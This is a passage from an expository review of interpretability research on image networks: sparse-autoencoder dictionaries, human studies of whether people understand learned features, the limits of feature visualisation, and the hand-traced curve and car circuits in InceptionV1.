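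According to *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), concept bottleneck models also describe an activation as a sum of directions with non-negative weights, but human labels determine the directions.

The shared objective doesn't take later layers into account, so a direction can be learned because it helps reconstruct one layer's activations, even if no later layer uses it. Whether the network uses a direction therefore has to be tested separately.

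### What the dictionaries contain

Curve detectors are probably the best-understood units in InceptionV1. Each unit in the family responds to curves in one orientation. Detailed plots of their responses show gaps in the family, which Olah and colleagues had described as covering every orientation. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the network's first five layers, with two to eight times as many features as units. She then measured the features' responses to artificial curves of many orientations and radii. Some features closely matched the known curve units, and others responded to orientations that no unit covered.

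This is better evidence than a plausible label on a random feature, because the gaps existed beforehand and nothing in an SAE's training refers to curves. However, orientation is continuous, and a curve at an in-between angle may weakly activate two neighbouring units. If so, an SAE with spare features may assign one to that mixture, and a larger SAE might divide the orientations more finely. The experiment also measured only what the features respond to. It did not remove them to see whether later layers rely on them.

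Gorton's SAEs also split polysemantic units. A unit that detected boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur boundary feature. Another, which responded to curves in two very different orientations, split into two single-curve features and a feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that this last feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. The double-curve feature shrank and the single-curve features grew, which fits her suspicion but also means that the list of features depends on the sparsity penalty the researcher chooses. She calls the paper a very early report and does not claim to have shown systematically that its examples are typical.

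The features an SAE finds also depend on which part of the network it is trained on. InceptionV1 divides its later layers into parallel branches, and Gorton at first trained on single branches to save computation. When she trained on a whole layer, even the feature most concentrated in the branch known for its curve detectors had only about 80% of its positive weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of superposition across layers, which an SAE trained on a single layer would capture only in part.

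Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, split units without learning a dictionary. They assume that a polysemantic unit has a different circuit feeding it for each of its meanings. For the 100 images that most activate unit k, they compute how much each unit i in the layer below contributed,

R_i = A_i · ∂A_k/∂A_i,

where A stands for activation. They then cluster the images by these contributions, usually into two groups, and treat each group as a "virtual" unit. In a ResNet-50, one unit separated into lipstick and boars, and another into printed letters and orcas. Clustering by contributions separated the images better than clustering by the whole layer's activations, which also reflect everything else in the picture. For a unit that responds to vegetation on the horizon, for instance, the activations vary with whether there is an airplane or a boat.

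Of the 2,048 units in the layer before the ResNet-50's classifier, a few hundred looked clearly polysemantic by this analysis, and most looked fairly pure. However, the analysis considered only each unit's strongest responses, and it relied on distances between images in CLIP's space rather than on human judgement. For one unit, CLIP separated dog ears from toy windmills, although the unit seems to respond to triangular shapes in both. K-means also returns two groups whether or not there are two meanings. It could split the toy car unit's images into "wheels alone" and "wheels with windows", although both are evidence for a car.

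Splitting a unit this way also leaves the network's signal unchanged. The next layer still receives the same number for lipstick and for a boar, so the information that distinguishes them has to come from other units.

In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained dictionaries on the newer networks DINOv2, a transformer that learns from images without labels, and SigLIP, which learns from captioned images as CLIP does. At a given level of sparsity, SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately than versions of NMF did. A dictionary of 16,000 features for DINOv2 included some that a list of concepts drawn up in advance would probably have missed, such as one for the shadows of dogs, one for the edges of petals, and one that responds to barbers but not to their clients.

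### Found or made

A dictionary can be accurate and readable even when much of its content comes from the method that produced it. Suppose that wheels and lettering often appear together, as they do on buses. In the toy example, an SAE with three features has to rebuild the vector (0.5, −0.87) as one part wheels and one part lettering, so the strengths add up to 2. An SAE with a fourth feature along (0.5, −0.87) can rebuild the vector with that feature alone, at strength 1. The sparsity penalty then favours this "lettered vehicle" feature, and the wheels feature may not activate on buses. Both dictionaries rebuild the activations exactly, but the number of features in the SAE determines whether the dictionary describes the layer as containing two concepts here or a compound of them.

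A researcher who trained SAEs on a network for pathology images describes similar problems in the post *Can Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Foundation Models Support the Lofty Goals*. Some concepts were scattered over several features, and no feature correlated with a known confounding variable that the network partly relied on to classify patients. This is one person's informal account, but the second problem is worrying because the network evidently had information that the SAEs did not isolate. The post also cites work that found interpretable SAE features in transformers with random weights, which have no learned computation to discover.

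The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed. Fel and colleagues trained the same SAE four times on the same activations, changing only the seed. They compared two dictionaries by pairing their features to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 when the dictionaries are identical. For a TopK SAE on DINOv2, the average was 0.542. They interpreted this, as a first approximation, as half of the concepts staying the same and half being replaced by unrelated ones. The same average would result if every feature had rotated by 57 degrees, which would make labels from one run no easier to reuse in another.

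Their remedy is to tie the dictionary to the data. In an archetypal SAE, every feature direction has to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. To keep the computation manageable, they first reduce the activations to 32,000 k-means centres and average those. A relaxed version lets each direction move a small distance away from its average. On DINOv2, with 2,000 features, the results were:

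| Method | Variance reproduced | Stability | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| original SAE | 83.9% | 0.710 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.542 | 141.6 |
| relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 5.9 |
| semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 5.4 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE is as stable as the older method and reconstructs the activations almost as well as the TopK SAE. About a tenth of the variance is still missing, and variance alone does not show how much that tenth affects the network's output. These dictionaries are also less sparse than the name suggests. Although 90% of the features are zero, about 200 are still active for each patch.

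The more stable dictionaries in the table also have a lower stable rank (last column), which is a rough count of the dimensions over which the features spread. Features that point in similar directions are easier to match between runs, so this may account for part of the gain in stability. Fel and colleagues consider a low stable rank desirable, as a sign of structure. Their published pseudocode also starts each feature at one of the centres, in a fixed order. Runs that share their centres would then share a starting point, and would agree more for a reason unrelated to the network.

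Stability alone is weak evidence, because a method that always returned the same arbitrary directions would score 1. Two further tests provide stronger evidence. In one, Fel and colleagues compared the classifier head's weights for each class, which are directions the network certainly relies on, with the closest dictionary feature. For a vision transformer and a dictionary of 32,000 features, the average similarity was 0.29 for the TopK SAE and 0.50 for the relaxed archetypal one. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the averages were 0.17 and 0.56, although with only 512 features the TopK SAE did better.

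The other test used collages of four objects, drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and checked whether each object had a feature that fired when it was present. On DINOv2, the TopK SAE was right 81% of the time and the relaxed archetypal SAE 94%. With 20 objects, a feature that never fires would be right 80% of the time, since each collage leaves out 16 of them, so the TopK result may mean very little. The archetypal result is much harder to dismiss, but the researchers set the dictionary size to the exact number of objects, which nobody knows for ordinary photographs.

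## Whether people understand the features

Researchers can compute a dictionary's reconstruction error, sparsity and stability without showing its features to anyone, but none of these metrics measures whether people can understand the features. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) replaces the question of whether a feature is interpretable with a measurement of human judgement, because philosophers have failed to find necessary and sufficient conditions for many everyday categories.

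Experimenters test whether a person understands a feature by showing them an explanation of it, usually a set of images that activate it strongly, and then asking them to predict which new images activate it and where in an image it fires, or to describe it. Experimenters can check the predictions against the network's activations. Agreement between different people's descriptions is weaker evidence, because people can agree on a wrong description.

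### Choosing between two images

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) reported what they believe was the first such experiment on a network's intermediate layers. Each trial in the main version went as follows.

1. The participant sees nine reference images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least.
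2. Two new photographs appear between them, one from each end of the unit's range.
3. The participant picks the photograph that activates the unit strongly and states how confident they are. Guessing would give 50%.

The network was InceptionV1. Some trials used photographs as references, and others used synthetic images made by *feature visualisation*. In this method, a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. Much of the earlier research on InceptionV1's units, including that of Olah and colleagues, relied on such images.

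Ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with synthetic images. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. With no references, they were close to chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts on convolutional networks did no better than lay people, and showing one reference image instead of nine lowered the scores to 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images. Units that researchers had selected as especially interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones, although a study this small could have missed a modest difference.

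Borowski and colleagues made the task easy so that they could estimate the most people could learn from such images. For the toy car unit, a participant would see nine cars and then choose between another car and, say, a plate of food. They would choose correctly without knowing that the unit responds more weakly to wheels alone or that stripes affect its response.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the same task to test whether larger networks and datasets had made units easier to understand. They compared nine networks, from InceptionV1 (which they call GoogLeNet) with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units, and 76,000 of those answers passed every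 quality check. With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than InceptionV1, although their accuracy on ImageNet varied from about 60% to 85%.

Those scores depend heavily on how easy the task is. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by taking the new photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of from the very ends of its range. These photographs still activate the unit more than about 99 in 100 others do, but accuracy dropped sharply with natural references and almost to chance with synthetic ones. Units that scored well in the easy version did not reliably score well in the harder one.

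The harder task may be unfair, because a unit may respond to different things at different strengths. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations, which would suggest this, but found only a smooth decline. A smooth distribution can still include responses to several things, as it would if a car unit responded weakly to many kinds of wheel. Either way, most participants had learned what the images that most strongly activate a unit look like, but not much about how it responds to other images.

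### Synthetic images that mislead

A feature visualisation can also be entirely wrong about what a unit does with photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but looks like a donut detector when someone visualises it. They combined an existing feather unit F, an existing donut unit D and a small added classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, the wiring amounts to

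B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C.

For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is 0, A equals D, and the program draws a donut. Geirhos and colleagues added this circuit to every unit in InceptionV1's last layer, which let them swap the visualisations of the whole layer around. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

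They also did this without a classifier. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than any photograph does, so an added component can stay inactive until the activation exceeds the highest level photographs produce, and then take over. In a ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units of one layer nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

No one expects to find such wiring in an ordinary network, but it works because the network processes synthetic images differently from photographs, and an unmodified network might do the same. Geirhos and colleagues therefore tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They visualised its last-layer units, each of which stands for a known class, and ran the resulting images through the network. They compared the activations in every layer with those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between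 two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes.

In the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity was close to 0, so those layers processed a photograph of a cat no more like the synthetic cat than like a photograph of a pizza. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This is convincing as a claim about the processing that leads up to the unit, but the visualisation might still correctly show what the unit detects. The test also covered only last-layer units.

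The paper also proves a more general limit. A visualisation approximates the input with the highest activation, and the location of a function's maximum says little about its values elsewhere. Compare the toy car unit, max(0, 0.9w + 0.7g − 0.8s − 0.5), with a unit that computes

max(0, 1.1w + 1.1g − 1.1s − 1.1).

Both units peak at 1.1 for wheels with windows and no stripes, and both have a minimum of 0. But wheels alone give 0.4 in the first unit and 0 in the second. Perfect visualisations of the two units would look the same, so a person could not use them to predict this difference. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of using the maximum and minimum is guaranteed to predict new activations better than always guessing the midpoint between them. A person is not even guaranteed to be able to tell whether a new activation will be closer to the maximum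 or the minimum.

The proof concerns the worst case, and feature visualisation may be much more reliable for ordinary units. Participants in the earlier experiments did learn something from the synthetic images. Photographs that strongly activate a unit have a similar limitation, because they also show only the top of its activation range. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

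### Units against dictionary features

These experiments all tested single units, and people may struggle with a unit because it is polysemantic. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested whether learned features are easier to understand than units (*Local vs distributed representations*, 2024; revised and published as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, 2026). For each of 80 units in a ResNet-50, they took the 300 images that activated it most, split the images' activations into directions using CRAFT, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Participants then did the two-image task for either the unit or its direction.

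The researchers noticed that people could often find the right answer by ruling out the wrong one. If the weakly activating references include monkeys and one of the new photographs shows a monkey, the other photograph is probably correct, whatever the unit responds to. So in a second experiment, they chose weakly activating references that showed the same categories of object as the strongly activating ones. They repeated this with VGG-16 in a third experiment.

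| Experiment | Units | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, matched categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, matched categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Dictionary features were easier to understand in all three experiments, and in both networks they became easier in deeper layers. Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers selected them. If a unit responds to cat faces and, less often, to the fronts of cars, the selected direction will probably be the one for cat faces. That direction should be easier to understand than the unit, but it accounts for only part of what the unit does, and the experiment doesn't test the rest. The researchers also say that matching the categories only partly removed the shortcut.

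People also found ResNet-50 easier to understand than VGG-16 when they judged dictionary features, but found the two about equally easy when they judged units. Earlier work on units had found VGG-16 slightly easier.

The 2024 version of the study reported that networks rely significantly more on the dictionary features than on the units. In the revised version, however, ablating a dictionary feature in VGG-16 lowered the class score only slightly more than ablating the unit did, and the difference in the ResNet-50 was not significant. So the features that people understood better were not clearly more important to the network.

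### Beating chance without an explanation

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people can do on the two-image task by ruling out the wrong photograph. The researchers reran the task for two of the nine networks from the 2023 comparison, but replaced the strongly activating references with images ranked 25,000th out of 50,000 by activation. These images carry almost no information about what a unit detects, so participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for the ResNet-50 (95% confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with 32-pixel patches (51.3 to 55.9).

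Raw scores for different networks therefore cannot be compared directly. Zimmermann and colleagues had reported 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and conclude that the order reverses. The ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline, and the transformer is about 26 points above its own.

But the result depends on the correction method. If participants understood a share k of the units and answered the rest at the baseline rate b, their score would be k + (1 − k)b. Solving for k gives 57.5% for the ResNet-50 and 56.9% for the transformer. The control therefore undermines the earlier ranking but doesn't establish the opposite one.

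### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that had no wrong photograph to rule out, and applied them to six vision transformers. Two, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, were trained on labelled images (supervised training). The other four were *foundation models*, large networks pretrained for use in many tasks: DINOv2, its successor DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. All four are the same size as ViT-B.

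1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the end of the network, with ten times as many features as the layer has dimensions.
2. Train a linear classifier on top of the network to recognise ImageNet's classes.
3. Take a fixed set of 559 images, one from each of 559 broad categories, and select the three features that matter most to the classifier's prediction for each image. Leave out features that fire on more than 10% of patches.
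4. Explain each feature with a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps of where it fires in them.
5. Ask participants either to click where the feature fires in a new photograph, or to describe the feature in a short text and rate their confidence from 1 to 5.

The study covered about 6,000 features, and the analysis used about 13,400 answers from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

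The clicking task measures *localizability*. A heatmap of the new photograph gives every pixel a value for how much it contributes to the feature's activation. Let p be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the value at the click, and let m be the corresponding share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

s = 0.5 · p/m, if p is less than m,

s = 0.5 + 0.5 · (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise.

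A click on a pixel with the mean value scores 0.5 for every feature, and a click on the peak scores 1. If a feature fires in one small spot, so that its mean is higher than the values of 80% of the pixels, a click on a pixel at the 90th percentile scores 0.75. If a feature is spread out and its mean is higher than the values of only half the pixels, the same click scores 0.9.

Clicking at random averages 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.35 for the compact feature and 0.5 for the spread-out one, although Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level. The score therefore somewhat disadvantages compact features. People also do not click at random. Someone who ignored the explanation and clicked on the main object would score well on any feature that fires on objects, and the formula does not correct for this.

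The written descriptions get two scores. *Plausibility* is how similar CLIP rates the description to crops of the nine photographs, taken around the places where the feature fires most. When the description and the crops come from different features, the average similarity is 0.19. *Agreement* is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured by a language model that turns sentences into vectors. CLIP is also one of the six networks under test, but six other scoring models gave similar results.

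| Network | Localizability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement, but it is the only supervised network of their size in the study. The smaller ViT-S was barely ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability. The evidence that supervised training in general produces more understandable features is therefore weaker than the number of answers suggests.

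People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a feature. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though these ranked last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. A researcher who browses a dictionary and finds that its features "make sense" has roughly the same kind of evidence as these confidence ratings.

The results could also depend on the sparse autoencoders. When Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each network with a different random seed, between 50% and 84% of the original features had a close match in the second autoencoder. When they used only those features, both supervised networks still ranked above all the foundation models. A second method of making heatmaps ranked the networks in a broadly similar order, but with only six networks the correlation between the two rankings (0.71) was not statistically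 significant.

The autoencoder also reproduced more of each layer in some networks than in others, and this difference is harder to dismiss. It reproduced about 71.5% of the variance for the two supervised networks, 73% for CLIP, 80% for DINOv2, 82% for DINOv3 and 90% for SigLIP. The dictionaries that people understood best therefore left out the most, and what they left out may be hard to understand. Colin and colleagues reply that reconstruction can't explain the scores, since ViT-S and ViT-B are reconstructed almost equally well but differ by 5.7 points on localizability. Reconstruction could still explain part of the gap between supervised networks and foundation models, though this comparison shows that it isn't the only cause.

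### Performance and locality

Colin and colleagues found no evidence that foundation models are harder to understand because they are more capable. They compared interpretability scores with performance on three tasks: classifying ImageNet images, labelling every region of an image, and telling which patches belong to the same object. None of the correlations was significant, and they conclude that interpretability is largely independent of capability.

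Six networks are too few to support that conclusion. Classification and region labelling correlated negatively with every human score, from −0.48 to −0.77, but even the strongest correlation, between plausibility and region labelling, was not significant (p = 0.072). The results are consistent with either a moderate tradeoff or none. DINOv2 and SigLIP classify about as accurately as CLIP but score roughly eight points lower on localizability, which counts against a strict tradeoff.

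The *locality* of a feature was a much better predictor. Colin and colleagues measured how concentrated each heatmap is with

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1),

where x lists the heatmap's n pixel values, ‖x‖₁ is their sum and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if all the pixels have the same value and 1 if only one pixel is active. For a heatmap with four pixels, two of them equally active, H is 0.59. Across the six networks, average locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement.

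A natural explanation is that people can point at and name what a feature responds to when it fires on a dog's ear, but have to guess what the active regions have in common when it fires across half the scene. The measurements may also exaggerate the link, since localizability and locality both come from heatmaps. Agreement is scored without heatmaps, and its correlation with locality was the weakest of the three and only just significant (p = 0.048).

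DINOv3 provides some further support. Its training explicitly encourages local features, and it scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2 on localizability. But this compares only two networks, which also differ in other ways, including patch size. To test whether locality makes features easier to understand, researchers would have to train otherwise identical networks with and without the part of the objective that encourages local features.

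Colin and colleagues also compared each network's judgements of similarity with people's. Networks that grouped broad categories as people do tended to have more understandable features, with correlations of about 0.85 on one dataset but weaker, non-significant ones on another. Agreement with people about fine visual detail did not predict how understandable the features were. With six networks and so many predictors, some strong correlations will appear by chance. The researchers also tested only features from the end of each network, so it isn't clear whether the same pattern holds for the edges, textures and object parts that earlier layers detect.

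### Comparing networks

Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models*, argue that the whole field should do more of this kind of comparison. Researchers have mostly built and compared explanation methods, and have done little to find out how understandable networks are or whether newer ones are easier to understand. The paper proposes comparing what different networks represent and compute, which existing tools allow, and measuring whether the people who rely on a network can understand it. It argues that independent evaluators should make those measurements, because experts may confirm what they already expect.

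The second proposal fits the results on confidence well. But a network's score also depends on the method used to explain it. The ResNet-50 and VGG-16 scored equally when people judged units but not when they judged dictionary features, and the two-image task had a different baseline for each network. A ranking would have to hold across different dictionaries and tasks before it could count as a ranking of the networks themselves.

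Most of these experiments test whether people know what a feature responds to. A 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, described in *Local vs distributed representations*, went a little further. It asked people to predict how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation, though this still tests only whether they understand how the image affects the unit. Synthetic images helped them, but not significantly more than other aids such as example photographs.

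People can recognize a feature without knowing how the network uses it. A person could click on every patch of stripes in a photograph and describe the toy unit's stripe input as everyone else does, without knowing that stripes lower the car unit's activation. The 2026 study selected features that mattered to a classifier, but participants never had to say which class a feature supported or whether it raised or lowered the score. Finding that out requires following the feature's outgoing weights into the next layer.

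## Circuits read from the weights by hand

Between 2018 and 2021, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI traced the weights of InceptionV1 from layer to layer by eye. Their work is the strongest early evidence that people can recover abstractions from a network's mechanism. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) treats the units as variables in a program and the weights as the code that computes each variable from earlier ones. Reading the program means understanding the units first, then the weights between them.

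### Three claims and how they could fail

The essay *Zoom In* makes three claims:

1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also understand.
3. Analogous features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

Olah and colleagues modelled this list on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which turned out to be badly wrong. They intend their own claims partly as advice on how to study networks, but each claim also has a factual part that experiments could refute.

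The first claim would fail if most of a network's computation ran through directions that match no describable property of an image. It would also fail if the apparent detectors tracked something else, for example, if a "dog head" unit actually responded to a kind of fur. The claim is hard to refute because anyone can say that a baffling unit is the wrong direction to look at and that the real features are spread over several units.

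The second claim is easier to test. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing its weights. The claim would fail if such predictions were usually wrong, or if the weights between two well-understood features looked arbitrary.

The third claim would fail if separately trained networks did equally well with different features. Correlated activations can't show whether two networks share a feature, since a fur detector in one and a dog-body detector in the other would fire on many of the same photographs. Olah and colleagues think circuits research could survive if this claim were false, but researchers might then have to concentrate on a few important networks and hope that these stop changing every year.

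### Ten units that respond to curves

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. They claim that these units respond to curves rather than to something that merely accompanies curves, respond to many kinds of curve, have no meaningful second function, and together cover all orientations.

Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded varied images. This makes it unlikely that some other kind of image activates the units just as strongly. The method reveals little about weaker activations, so the researchers examined one unit, 379, over its whole range. They sampled photographs at regular intervals of activation, including the negative values that the ReLU would set to zero. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of these photographs by hand, without seeing their activations.

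Curves in the unit's preferred orientation activated it most strongly. Imperfect curves, which were too flat or slightly tilted, produced weak positive activations. Activations around zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, and the most negative activations came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

This gives a much fuller picture than a set of top images does, but it also showed that the unit fires in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and is silent or nearly silent on most of the images that Cammarata labelled as curves. The researchers attribute this at least partly to labelling errors, which have a larger effect because clear curves are so rare.

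They therefore measured how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's average activation. If 90 images activate a unit at strength 1 and ten activate it at strength 10, the ten contribute 100 of the total activation of 190, or 53%, although they are a tenth of the images. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of unit 379's activation.

That leaves 45%. Cammarata had trouble spotting faint curves after looking at hundreds of images, because he began to see afterimages. To check for curves he had missed, the researchers drew a picture of whatever would excite the earlier units that had activated unit 379, and many of these pictures contained subtle curves. This is weak evidence that he had missed curves. The earlier units are mainly curve and line detectors, so the method would probably draw curves for any image that activated unit 379, even by mistake.

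Artificial drawings gave clearer results than photographs. Many of the photographs that most activated unit 379 showed clocks, so the unit might have been responding to clocks rather than curves. Plain drawn arcs avoid this ambiguity, and the best drawings raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average. The colour of the shape and whether it was filled in made little difference. When the researchers gradually rounded an angle into a curve, the response grew at each step.

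The drawings also showed that the units are fragile, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature moved their activation by several standard deviations. The ten units also leave gaps between the orientations they respond to. Other units that respond to two curves help fill these gaps, as do some of the features Gorton later found.

### Curves in the weights

Most of these experiments measure only how the unit responds to images. The researchers examined the weights to find out how the network builds the unit. The main inputs to the mixed3b curve units are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each pair of units, with one weight for each relative position.

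When an early and a late curve detector have the same orientation, the positive weights in this grid form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it. The late unit's activation therefore rises when the early detector fires at points along that curve. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve.

The negative weights seem to do useful work. Early curve detectors also respond weakly to curves turned upside down, whereas the late ones don't. Suppose that, at one point on the arc, an early detector gives 1 for an upright curve and 0.2 for an inverted one, that its opposite does the reverse, and that their weights are +1 and −1:

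- upright curve: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- inverted curve: 0.2 − 1 = −0.8

Adding up the points along the arc keeps these signs, and the ReLU then removes the response to the inverted curve. (The numbers are invented.)

The same pattern appears for every pair of early and late detectors with similar orientations, and it rotates with the preferred orientation. This regularity is the best evidence that the reading is right, because a person could read a shape into one grid by chance but could not use a chance resemblance to predict what the other grids look like before inspecting them.

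However, the grids only approximate the weights that the network uses. Between the two layers, InceptionV1 passes the activations through a small intermediate layer with its own ReLU. Olah and colleagues multiplied the weights into and out of this intermediate layer together and ignored the ReLU. They also set aside many smaller weights whose role they don't understand. Each may be negligible, but a hundred inputs with weights of 0.02 can contribute as much as two inputs with weights of 1.

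### Rebuilding the circuit

To check their understanding, the researchers rebuilt the circuit without copying the trained weights. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers. Edge detectors feed into detectors for short lines, which feed into detectors for longer lines and small curves, which feed into the final curve detectors. The circuit has around 50,000 weights, but far fewer rules can specify them, because rotating one pattern gives the weights for a whole family of units.

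*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the artificial units respond to drawn curves in roughly the same way as the trained units, across a range of radii and orientations. The match is weaker when colour and texture vary, because the trained units tolerate that variation much better. The rules used to build the artificial units therefore capture more of how the network detects curves than of how it ignores colour and texture.

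The rebuilt circuit shows that the algorithm works, but it doesn't show by itself that InceptionV1 uses this algorithm, since other weights might produce the same responses. The patterns in the trained weights are evidence that it does, and the two kinds of evidence together are much more convincing than either alone.

A stricter test would include the rest of the network. In an online discussion of the essay by Olah and colleagues, one commenter worried that researchers might explain 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% did something important. Another proposed rebuilding only the understood part and measuring how much performance drops. A large drop would suggest the explanation was missing a lot, even if every statement in it were true.

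### Wheels below, windows above

The car detector, unit 447 in mixed4c, shows how the same approach works for objects. It sits well past the middle of the network and combines windows above with wheels below. In Olah and colleagues' diagram, its main inputs are three units in the previous layer that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels.

In the description "wheels below windows", only "below" can be read from the weights. Someone who knew nothing about the input units could still see from the grids of weights that one unit counts when it fires above and another when it fires below. People learn that these units respond to windows and wheels by studying photographs and synthetic images. As Olah puts it, "the weights can only be understood if we understand the neurons." The first layer is an exception, since its inputs are colours.

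The reading therefore did not come from the weights alone, and a mistaken label would carry over into the interpretation of the circuit. If the "wheel" unit actually responded to any dark disc, the circuit would detect dark discs below glass, and the grids would look the same.

Logical words such as "and" and "or" also depend on more than the pattern of weights. Take the toy car unit without its stripe input, max(0, 0.9w + 0.7g − c), and vary only the constant:

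| Constant c | Wheels alone | Windows alone | Both | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | wheels and windows |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 | wheels or windows |

A diagram of the weights would be identical in both cases, so a person also needs the constant and the typical strength of each input to choose between the two descriptions.

In the network's dog-head circuit, one set of units spanning three layers responds to heads facing left and a mirrored set responds to heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Later units respond to heads facing either way, so the circuit implements an "or". The two pathways that training produced are informative because a simpler design could have responded to eyes, snout and fur in any arrangement. Olah and colleagues note that parts of the head also influence the later units directly.

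Olah also reports that when the researchers removed the unit for right-facing heads with necks from this circuit, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This is better evidence than a general fall in accuracy would be, because the direction in the label predicts which animals are affected.

In this network, human concepts describe how the car feature forms much better than they describe what happens to it in the next layer, where the car signal spreads over units that mainly detect dogs. A photograph of a car activates the car unit because it shows wheels below windows, but nothing about dogs explains why the car unit should then activate a dog unit. A person can still state each weight and its sign, but a graph with one node per unit would have to label the dog unit something like "dog, or sometimes car".

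### How much of the network the group explained

In a 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. The first five layers contain 1,056 units, so if coverage means the share of units, the group understood about 850 of these and about a quarter of the remaining 9,000. Olah added that no human understood any non-trivial network.

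Not all of those 3,000 units were studied as closely as the curve detectors, which the researchers expected to spend a week on and spent months on. *Curve Detectors* says that they had nonetheless understood the basics at first glance, and that the basics of most families are easy to understand. That may be true, but a glance can't rule out a second function or show what a unit's weak activations mean. Most of the 3,000 labels must therefore rest on much less evidence than the label "curve".

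The researchers also chose curves partly for convenience. Artificial curves are easy to draw, the units are only a few layers from the pixels, and most researchers already accept that networks contain edge detectors, which are only slightly simpler. Because of rotational symmetry, one explanation also covers a whole family of units. The findings about curves are still reliable, but curves are a poor sample of the network. Selection may be less of a problem for individual units, since participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues did not find hand-picked units significantly easier to interpret than random ones, but that experiment did not test circuits.

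Even curve-related units are harder to label with confidence one layer later, in mixed4a. One unit there first looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with odd responses at two other orientations. Photographs then suggested that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. The researchers classify it as a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions and use it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

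### Other networks

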